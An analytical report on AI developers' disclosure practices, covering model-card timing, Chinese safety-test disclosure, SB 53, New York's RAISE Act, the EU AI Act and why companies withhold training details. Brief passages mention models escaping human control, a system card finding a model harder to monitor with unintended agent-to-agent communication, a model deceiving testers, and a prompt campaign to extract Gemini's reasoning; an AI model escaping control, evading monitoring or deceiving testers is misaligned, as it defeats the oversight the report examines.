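Campsie and colleagues cover several other recent models on their website, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. They list the month each model was released but not the date of its card, so their collection is better evidence that companies document these models than that they publish the documents on time.

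A July 2026 claim that Gemini 3.5 had no model card was wrong, or soon out of date, for at least Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ask Sage's 13 July list links to a card for that model. The claim might have been true on launch day, if the card came out after the model, or true of another version, since the list does not include a Gemini 3.5 Pro.

xAI has improved less evenly. It published cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.6, but the gap at Grok 4.20 means that a customer could not count on finding one for each new version. In Ask Sage's list, all ten Anthropic models have a link to a card or to the company's collection of cards, as do 15 of the 18 OpenAI models. The three exceptions are GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. Ask Sage lists only models that it can supply, and it does not record how late each card was.

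### The count of 857 Chinese releases

The largest count of missing safety results concerns China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, gives the main results:

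| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the specific model, by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no results for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows are calculated by subtraction from the published totals. Even among the 31 releases with their own results, more than two-thirds had none at launch.

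The count is good evidence that these companies rarely published safety results. It does not show that they tested only 3.6 per cent of their models, because a developer may test privately. Outsiders also test these models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them as medium risk. But CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so the results are of little help to customers choosing a model.

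The total also does not show whether disclosure was getting better or worse. It combines almost six years of releases, and in 2021 hardly any developer published tests for dangerous capabilities. If the count treats each size or variant of a model as a release, a company that publishes many small open-weight models will have a far lower percentage than one that sells a few large ones. A fair comparison with American companies would need the same counting rules and would preferably cover only flagship models. The Ask Sage figures for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a large gap would remain, but they are based on a small selection of models and count a card shared by several versions as covering each of them.

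Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes a change since the count ended. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Other steps she mentions, such as Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, may make a model safer without giving the public more information about it. Tencent's card is the clearest improvement in disclosure, but a single card is not enough to establish a pattern.

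### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily committed at the White House to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases", covering safety evaluations, limitations and risks to society. The commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the companies set no deadline for the reports.

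Under this wording, the promise probably did not cover GPT-4.1, since OpenAI had already released stronger models. It more likely covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google introduced as its most intelligent model and let the public use. It also more likely covered deep research, given its test scores, although it is debatable whether that was a new model or a new product. But the promise set no deadline, so a card that came three weeks late did not break its literal terms.

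Sixteen companies, now including xAI and Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to its value to society. They did not promise a system card for each model or set a deadline for publishing one. The British lawmakers who asked Google to define deployment were trying to fill that gap.

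No signatory appears to have formally withdrawn from either set of promises, so any weakening would have to show in the companies' own policies and conduct. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a new clause under which OpenAI could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI undertook to say publicly if it did so, and the clause does not change its promise to publish. The same revision affects publication more directly by removing persuasion from the list of risks that OpenAI tracks. The framework therefore no longer requires OpenAI to produce the persuasion rating that it included in the deep research card in February.

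Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) found major gaps in how xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed their risk assessments. xAI, Z.ai and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that concluded leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company can loosen a protocol and still publish its test results, so this is stronger evidence about the companies' safety rules than about their openness. The promises to publish were weak from the start, and a company could publish late, or skip a model it considered minor, without having to change them. Legislators later set fixed deadlines.

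### Models used only inside a company

The documentation lag also misses everything that happens before release. Suppose a company's staff start using a new model in January to write code and run experiments, and the company releases it in June with a full card. The lag is zero, even though staff used the model for five months with no public account of its risks. If the company never releases the model, there is no lag to measure.

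OpenAI's o3 is a mild example of the delay. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 and built deep research on an early version of it in February 2025, but published its card only when it released o3 itself in April. Internal models matter more as they become more capable, and Thorbecke mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, so the public gets an account of those models whether or not they are launched. To measure the delay for an internal model, outsiders would also need to know when staff began using it, which developers rarely disclose.

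## Separating required disclosure from voluntary disclosure

A developer that publishes more in 2026 than in 2025 may have become more open, or it may be obeying the law. The EU has required a public summary of training data for new models since 2 August 2025, and California has required large frontier developers to publish safety information since 1 January 2026. OpenAI and Google stopped publishing most training details in 2023, before either requirement existed. The laws may explain part of the growth in published safety findings and some of the cards that now appear on release day.

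### Taking the law out of a comparison

The first step is to date each duty and note who sees the result.

| From | Duty | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU: summary of training content, for new models | The public |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: technical documentation | Officials, on request |
| 1 January 2026 | California: safety framework and transparency reports | The public |
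| 1 January 2026 | California: incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | State officials |
| 1 January 2026 | California: documentation of training data, under a separate law | The public |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: the RAISE Act | The public and state officials |
| 2 August 2027 | EU: summary of training content, for models released before August 2025 | The public |

Counting only the disclosures that no law requires can create a false decline when a new law takes effect. Suppose a company publishes the same ten items in 2025 and 2026, and a law that starts in January 2026 requires four of them. Its count of voluntary disclosures falls from ten to six, although it still publishes the same items. The scorer should remove those four items from both years, which leaves six in each.

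The Transparency Index does not need this correction yet. The flagship models in its 2025 edition were all released before August 2025, when none of the duties in the table applied to them, although some companies may already have been preparing to comply. A 2026 edition would be the first to cover both voluntary and required disclosure.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any company that trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls such a company a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper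 expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report needs only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They must publish the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

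The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Tests for bias, child safety and answers about self-harm are therefore mostly outside the law, as are all eight training details, from parameter count to cost. Even within that scope, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", as a committee of the California State Assembly observed.

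The law is stricter about timing. Developers must now publish at least the required summary by the time they release a covered model, so a model card published on release day in 2026 is weaker evidence that a developer is willing to disclose than one published on release day in 2023. The law makes no general exception for previews. It exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might try to describe an experimental release that way, but the argument would be hard to sustain if any member of the public could use the model.

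Ask Sage had found no card for Grok 4.20 by July 2026, but that doesn't prove that xAI broke the law. The required facts could be on an ordinary web page, or the model might not meet the definition of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Coverage also depends on computing power. Meta's published figure for its largest Llama 3 model is well under half the threshold, but outsiders can't do the same check for o3. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

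Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

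A large developer can also incur the penalty by breaking its own framework. A company may voluntarily promise in that document to publish more than the law requires, but the extra disclosure is then no longer entirely optional. The company could still drop the promise by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Any count of disclosures should label such items separately.

### New York's RAISE Act

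New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can account for disclosures published in 2026 only if developers were preparing early. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendment aligned the act with California's law.

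The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with one that uses California's thresholds, transparency report requirement and grounds for redaction. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company approaches it. Frameworks may therefore get longer in 2027 because the law requires more detail. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

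Most of the other differences concern what developers must tell officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts and renew it every two years.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act requires disclosure about training data. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used in training. They must use a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 and publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027, so OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 don't need a summary yet. In the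 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, the Commission sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. The Act gave the Commission no power to fine model providers until August 2026.

In the template, a company names the main public datasets it used and the websites it scraped most heavily (for large companies, the top tenth of domains by volume of content). It also says whether it used licensed material, users' data or AI-generated data, and describes how it respected copyright opt-outs. It reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and PaLM's 780 billion would both go in the middle box. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A novelist could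 learn from it that a company had scraped a particular website heavily, but not whether her books were in the data.

A California law separate from SB 53 imposes a similar duty. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes it as an existing law that required developers to post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026 for generative AI released to Californians since the start of 2022.

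Safety findings come under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Because that condition is so loose, a scorer can seldom show that the Code required a particular public disclosure.

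### Marking up a 2026 system card

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when SB 53 was in force. The computing power used to train the model almost certainly exceeds the law's threshold, and OpenAI's revenue is far above the minimum for a large developer.

| Part of the card | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|
| Assessment under OpenAI's safety framework, from page 71 | Yes, but only a summary of the catastrophic risks |
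| Finding that the model had become harder to monitor | Unclear: yes if it forms part of that assessment |
| Section on unintended communication between AI agents | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Appendix on two smaller models | Unclear: depends on their computing power |
| Results on prompt injection | Mostly no |
| Tests of behaviour towards users under 18 | No |
| Names of two tests OpenAI dropped, with reasons | No |
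| Page on data and training | No; the EU and California require separate documents |

On this reading, most of the 60-odd pages on behaviour and safeguards before page 71 go beyond what the law requires. Leaving out the drop in monitorability might still have been risky, because the omission could have made a reassuring statement about control misleading.

The "yes" in the first row also doesn't mean that OpenAI published the assessment because of SB 53, since OpenAI had already given risk ratings in its deep research card in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice. The law mainly makes it harder for OpenAI to stop publishing such assessments. Its effect is more likely to show at companies that had published little before it. xAI's long card of August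 2026 is consistent with this, although the company had already published shorter ones.

### What officials receive and the public does not

Governments can learn more about frontier models while the public learns less, because the two receive separate documents. The clearest example is the technical documentation required by Annex XI of the EU AI Act, which covers a model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin and quantity of its data, the computing power used in training, and known or estimated energy use. The AI Office can now demand the same kinds of facts about a new Gemini model that Google published for PaLM, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see those facts.

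SB 53 creates a similar division for models that companies use internally before release, or never release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information. New York has the same exemptions, and its first annual report is due in 2028.

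Legislators reasoned that releasing such reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is persuasive for a weakness nobody has fixed, but less so for an incident resolved years earlier. California's exemption covers both because it has no end date. SB 53 does not prevent a company from publishing the same information itself, as Anthropic does for some internal models in its Risk Reports.

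Federal testing is more secretive, because the government has withheld even the rules. The executive order of June 2026, summarised in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also directed them to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence. That access is subject to confidentiality and "nondisclosure" requirements, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

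The White House announced that the framework was ready by 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), objects that the public does not know which companies take part or what legal authority the framework has. The government replied on 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The questions still open include which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

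It is hard to judge a developer whose system card omits the results of federal tests, because the developer may have chosen to leave them out or may have agreed to terms that forbid publication. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the terms. Requests for other federal records are unlikely to help quickly, since the backlog of freedom-of-information requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

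Outside audits could narrow the gap if the companies publish the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December 2026, which it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. The companies agreed to announce only the roadmap, and did not commit to publishing what the auditors find.

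## Testing whether competitive secrecy explains the withholding

Competitive secrecy, which means withholding information because rivals could use it, is the best single explanation for why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish so few training details. It fits the kinds of facts they withhold, when OpenAI and Google stopped publishing them, and much of what the companies have said about why. It works less well for open-weight developers, which release their models but say little about where their training data came from. Copyright lawsuits are a more likely reason for that silence. Competitive secrecy also does little to explain missing safety findings, because rivals couldn't do much with most of them.

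### What each explanation predicts

If competition explains the withholding, companies should withhold facts that a rival could copy, such as how much data to use or how to divide training into stages, but publish facts that a rival couldn't use, even awkward ones. They should disclose less as more revenue comes to depend on their models, and companies that earn little from selling models should disclose more. Competitive secrets also lose value with age, so companies would have little reason to guard the details of retired models.

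If companies withheld information to protect their reputations rather than their competitive position, they would hide embarrassing findings whether or not rivals could use them, and they would publish technical facts that made them look good. They would also disclose less after bad press, whether their revenue was rising or falling.

The two explanations are easiest to tell apart using facts that are flattering but easy for competitors to copy, or embarrassing but of little use to them. If a fact is both embarrassing and useful to competitors, either explanation could account for withholding it.

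| Fact | If the fear is rivals | If the fear is bad publicity |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a record-breaking model | Withhold | Publish |
| A cheaper way to train | Withhold | Publish |
| Very high energy use | Withhold | Withhold |
| A model that deceived its testers | Publish | Withhold |

### Why a company might hide good news

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia modelled costly disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). He started from the puzzle of why companies withhold information at all. If disclosure is free and investors know that a company has information, they will assume that its silence hides something bad. The best of the silent companies will therefore disclose to escape suspicion, which lowers the average quality of those still silent. This repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

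Verrecchia added a cost to disclosure, which can arise when competitors learn from what a company publishes. Some companies then stay silent, because investors can no longer tell whether they are hiding bad news or withholding news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

Suppose investors think a laboratory's new model could be worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely. Only the laboratory knows the true value. It can prove that value by publishing technical details, but rivals will then copy some of the work, which will cost the laboratory $10 million. If the model is worth $20 million, the laboratory ends up with $10 million whether or not it publishes, because investors who see no publication assume the model is worth between $0 and $20 million and value it at the average. Only laboratories with models worth more than $20 million therefore gain by publishing.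 In this example the cut-off is twice the cost of publishing, until that cost reaches $50 million and no laboratory publishes.

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Investors' valuation of a silent laboratory | What a laboratory with a $50 million model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nobody | – | Publishes and is worth $50 million |
| $10 million | Those below $20 million | $10 million | Publishes, since $40 million beats $10 million |
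| $30 million | Those below $60 million | $30 million | Stays silent, since $30 million beats $20 million |
| $50 million | Everybody | $50 million | Stays silent, since $50 million beats $0 |

The more a disclosure would help competitors, the more likely companies are to withhold good results as well as poor ones. A company that withholds a fact that would have impressed people is therefore probably protecting it from competitors.

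Companies can also hide embarrassing facts more easily in an industry where "proprietary" is a normal answer. If disclosing costs $10 million, investors value a laboratory that discloses nothing at $10 million, even if its model is worthless. If disclosing costs $30 million, they value the same laboratory at $30 million, because more of the companies that stay silent have decent models. Competitive secrecy and having something to hide can therefore reinforce each other as explanations.

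Verrecchia treated the cost of disclosure as fixed and did not model rivals. For AI developers, that cost varies greatly from fact to fact, and customers, courts and regulators matter as well as investors.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, for leaving so much out of the GPT-4 report, but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Citing safety makes a company look better than citing competition, so his admission that safety came second is fairly strong evidence for the competitive explanation. In September 2024, when OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model, it again cited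 competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Google gave the Transparency Index team different reasons for different facts, which Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records:

| What Google withheld about Gemini 2.5 | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Risk to trade secrets, and security weaknesses that reverse engineering could expose |
| Cost | Competitors could learn about its research spending and product plans |
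| Public datasets and data made by people | Attackers could tamper with the data or reconstruct it |
| Energy and carbon | Precise, consistent measurement isn't yet feasible, and no standard method exists |
| Amount of data, mix of languages, length of training | None given |

The reason for withholding energy use is the least convincing, because Google had published a figure for LaMDA in 2022. The index also accepted estimates and asked for only one significant figure.

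Anthropic gave the same answer on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and is withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. The Stanford CRFM report records this answer for the 22 indicators on the resources that go into a model, and also for the detailed architecture, the speed and computing needs of the finished model, its weights, its numerical precision, and plans for future models. Anthropic did not give this answer on any of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards. It said it kept some safety tests private because publishing them could create safety risks and the tests might end up in training data.

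This distribution would be expected if competitive secrecy explained the withholding, but a company's stock answers are weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave the same answer about water use as about the size of its dataset. On licensed data, it added that naming the sources would not necessarily make development more responsible, which is an argument about the value of transparency rather than about competition. On government contracts and three other questions about customers and users, it said only that it could not disclose the information.

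Energy and carbon figures are more sensitive than they look, which partly supports Anthropic's argument. The index team's sample answer estimates energy use by dividing the number of operations by a conversion factor for a known chip. A rival could reverse the calculation to estimate computing power from an energy figure. A rival could also estimate it from water use, though much more roughly.

A company would rather describe a withheld fact as commercially valuable than as embarrassing or legally dangerous, so what companies withhold is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give.

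### Where the pattern fits

Companies withhold training details more than any other class of information. In the 2025 index, they earned 15 per cent of the points for the properties of their data and 26 per cent for computing power, compared with 69 per cent for how they release their models. They earned 25 per cent for information on use. Competitive secrecy could explain some of that low score too, since a list of a company's largest customers would be valuable to a rival's sales team.

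Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power, which also fits the competitive secrecy explanation. The finding is uncertain because it relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has to guess the figures that companies withhold. The biggest spenders also attract the most lawsuits and press attention, so several causes would produce the same result.

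The timing fits competitive secrecy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and published the GPT-4 report less than four months later, when it had a popular product to defend. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Once one leading company stops sharing, the others give away information and get nothing back, so even a company that preferred openness would have a reason to stop.

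Better evidence comes from the flattering facts that companies withheld. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, a remarkable number at the time. GPT-4's parameter count and the computing power used to train it would probably have impressed people too, so a company worried mainly about its image would have had little reason to hide them. In Verrecchia's terms, OpenAI withheld good news, which is worthwhile only when disclosing it would harm the company in some other way.

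Developers and the index team disagree about how much disclosure would hurt a company competitively. Rishi Bommasani told Stanford HAI in 2023 that the team had designed most of the indicators to ask about specific matters, to avoid conflict with competitive interests. In its reply on computing power, Google said that competitors could combine several harmless-looking numbers to work out its approach.

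Google is right about the arithmetic. The formula that reproduces GPT-3's training computation links operations, parameters and tokens, so anyone who knows two can calculate the third. If a company disclosed 5 × 10²⁵ operations and 10 trillion tokens, each to one significant figure, a rival would calculate about 830 billion active parameters. Because the disclosed figures are rounded, the true number would lie between about 500 billion and 965 billion.

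That estimate could help a rival decide how large a model to build, but not how to build it. Competitors may also learn more from hiring each other's staff than from any published number. Keeping information from the public therefore probably protects companies from rivals less than they would like, though they might still think it worthwhile.

Rivals try to copy leading models. Google reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone it (Android Authority, 2026). The attackers tried to make the model reveal more of its internal reasoning. This supports the explanation that developers hide reasoning text to protect it from competitors. It is weaker evidence that they withhold the amount of training data for the same reason, because the attackers were learning from Gemini's answers, which anyone can obtain, and did not need a technical report.

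### IBM and the companies that sell to businesses

IBM publishes almost everything Google describes as a trade secret or a security risk. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* names the five largest public sources of data for its Granite models, including the web collection FineWeb, and four suppliers of licensed data, including the engineering association IEEE. IBM trained Granite 3.0 8B on 12 trillion tokens and estimates that about 80 per cent of the non-code text was in English. It also describes its rules for discarding low-quality pages, such as those with bullet points on more than 90 per cent of lines.

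IBM's openness shows that a commercial developer can publish these facts and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so without greater competitive harm. IBM used 5.66 × 10²³ operations to train the model, less than twice as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and about one sixty-seventh of Meta's figure for its largest Llama 3 model. A frontier developer would learn little from how IBM trained such a small model.

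IBM also gains more from disclosure than OpenAI does. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as a Granite selling point from the beginning. IBM's business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they have more reason than a chatbot user to ask where the data came from. In Verrecchia's model, a firm discloses when the benefit exceeds the cost, and IBM has a larger benefit and a smaller cost than OpenAI.

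The wider comparison only partly supports this. Wan and colleagues class a company as business-focused if it offers its model through a programming interface but has no consumer app. The four such companies, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68 points, and they earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. All four also filed their own reports with the index team, which tends to raise a company's score. The other three companies that filed, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, so a 32-point gap remains among companies that filed.

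Amazon is the exception in the business-focused group. It scored zero on the properties of its data and 11 per cent on computing power, the same as Google on both. Amazon sells to businesses but also competes with the frontier developers, and its disclosure of training details resembles theirs. One company that refused to take part in the 2025 index argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. Customer demand therefore seems to encourage disclosure mainly where a company has few valuable secrets.

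### Rivals that give away their models

Open weights are harder for the theory to explain. The weights are the most valuable thing a rival could copy, and Anthropic lists its own as proprietary information, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba published theirs. DeepSeek also described how it trained R1 to reason, in enough detail that other researchers soon began trying to reproduce it.

The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points in 2025, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Some of that gap comes from the highest scorer in each group, IBM and Writer. Without them, the averages are 39 and 30. Among the remaining companies, the open group still scored higher on computing power, with 25 per cent against 5 per cent for the closed group. A company that has already given away its model has less left to protect, so disclosing how many chips it used does it little further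 harm.

Whether a company gives its model away can depend on commercial stakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to AI models was not its business. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds DeepSeek, which may therefore depend less on selling access than OpenAI does. A company behind the leaders can also gain users and reputation by giving its work away. Mistral moved away from open release when it kept the weights of its 2025 flagship model closed.

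These cases fit the theory that secrecy depends on how a company earns its money. They also count against the simpler claim that competition makes every developer secretive, since DeepSeek and Alibaba compete fiercely with each other and with American companies.

### Silence that rivals do not explain

If companies withheld information only to keep it from rivals, they would release it once it was too old to help them. GPT-4 is more than three and a half years old, and much better models are available to everyone, so knowing its size would hardly help a competitor, yet OpenAI appears never to have published the figure. xAI's behavior fits the theory better, since in August 2025 it released the weights of its model from the year before. OpenAI might reply that a series of old figures would reveal how it makes decisions, or it might see nothing to gain from publishing. Lawsuits are another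 possible reason for withholding, since information about a retired model can still be evidence in court.

Some of the missing information would have been useless to rivals even when it was new. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered direct questions about whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to American or British government evaluators. A yes or no would have revealed almost nothing to OpenAI about how to build a model. Under the Seoul commitments, which Google had signed, companies were also supposed to share with their home governments any details they withheld from the public. Competitive secrecy therefore can't justify silence about whether a government had tested the model.

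Test results show a similar imbalance. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk tests by the time they released their models. A hacking test score reveals no more about how a model was trained than a mathematics test score does. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reports of risks could expose the developer to lawsuits from people or businesses the model harms. Legal risk or fear of bad publicity would explain this difference better than competition does.

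### Copyright lawsuits

Competition, copyright claims, security and haste can all lead a company to publish less, but they affect different facts:

| Fact | Competition | Copyright lawsuits | Security and misuse | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of data sources | Withhold | Withhold | Perhaps withhold | Publish late |
| Amount of data | Withhold | Publish | Publish | Publish late |
| Computing power and cost | Withhold | Publish | Publish | Publish late |
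| Architecture | Withhold | Publish | Perhaps withhold | Publish late |
| Safety test results | Publish | Publish | Withhold dangerous details | Publish late |

OpenAI and Google withhold the first three facts and most of the fourth, which matches the competition column. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the architecture and the amount of data but say little about its sources, which is closer to the lawsuits column.

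A company that lists its training sources may reveal who can sue it, and the legal risk is large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that authors brought over pirated copies of their books.

Meta may have withheld its data sources more because of legal risk than because of competition. Its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named a collection called Books3 among the sources, and authors who sued Meta that July relied on the paper. Less than two weeks after they sued, Meta released Llama 2 and described the data only in general terms. It still published the amount of data, as one would expect from a company more worried about lawsuits than about competitors. The timing doesn't prove the motive, because Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit, but other copyright cases had already made the risk obvious.

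Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's withholding. Programmers had sued it over its coding tools in November 2022, but the first big cases from authors came in mid-2023, after the GPT-4 report. A copyright claim would also give OpenAI no reason to hide the number of chips it used. Sutskever told The Verge that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material, so the company may have had both competitive and legal motives.

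IBM's disclosure is also consistent with the legal explanation. IBM removes data that comes from websites known to share pirated or harmful material, and discards code that lacks a permissive licence. It advertises Granite by contrasting it with models trained on pirated data. A company that has checked its sources can name them with less legal risk, so IBM's openness may result as much from cleaner data as from low commercial stakes.

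Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the Chinese developers' withholding, because they are harder to sue in American courts. They may have a different reason to be vague about data. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. A developer that had done this would be unlikely to want to list that output as a source.

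A company concerned mainly about legal risk can also claim trade secrecy. xAI sued in federal court to block AB 2013, California's law on training data documentation. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, xAI argued that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its training process and violate its right to free speech. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their documentation by the deadline, in varying depth. The lawsuit suggests that xAI cares a great deal about keeping the information private, but it doesn't show that rivals are the reason. Trade-secret protection is one of the few arguments a court would accept, whatever the company's motive.

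### Security and misuse

Some information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could help someone repeat it, and an attacker who knows which websites a developer uses for training could plant misleading text there. Architecture is a less clear case, since details of a model's design might help someone attack it but would help a rival developer more.

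Security concerns can't explain most of the missing training details. An attacker would gain little from knowing what a training run cost or what share of the data is in each language. Anthropic and Google have both cited security when withholding some information, yet both earned the index's point for describing how they protect their model weights from theft. A company that can safely outline its defences could probably outline its training data too.

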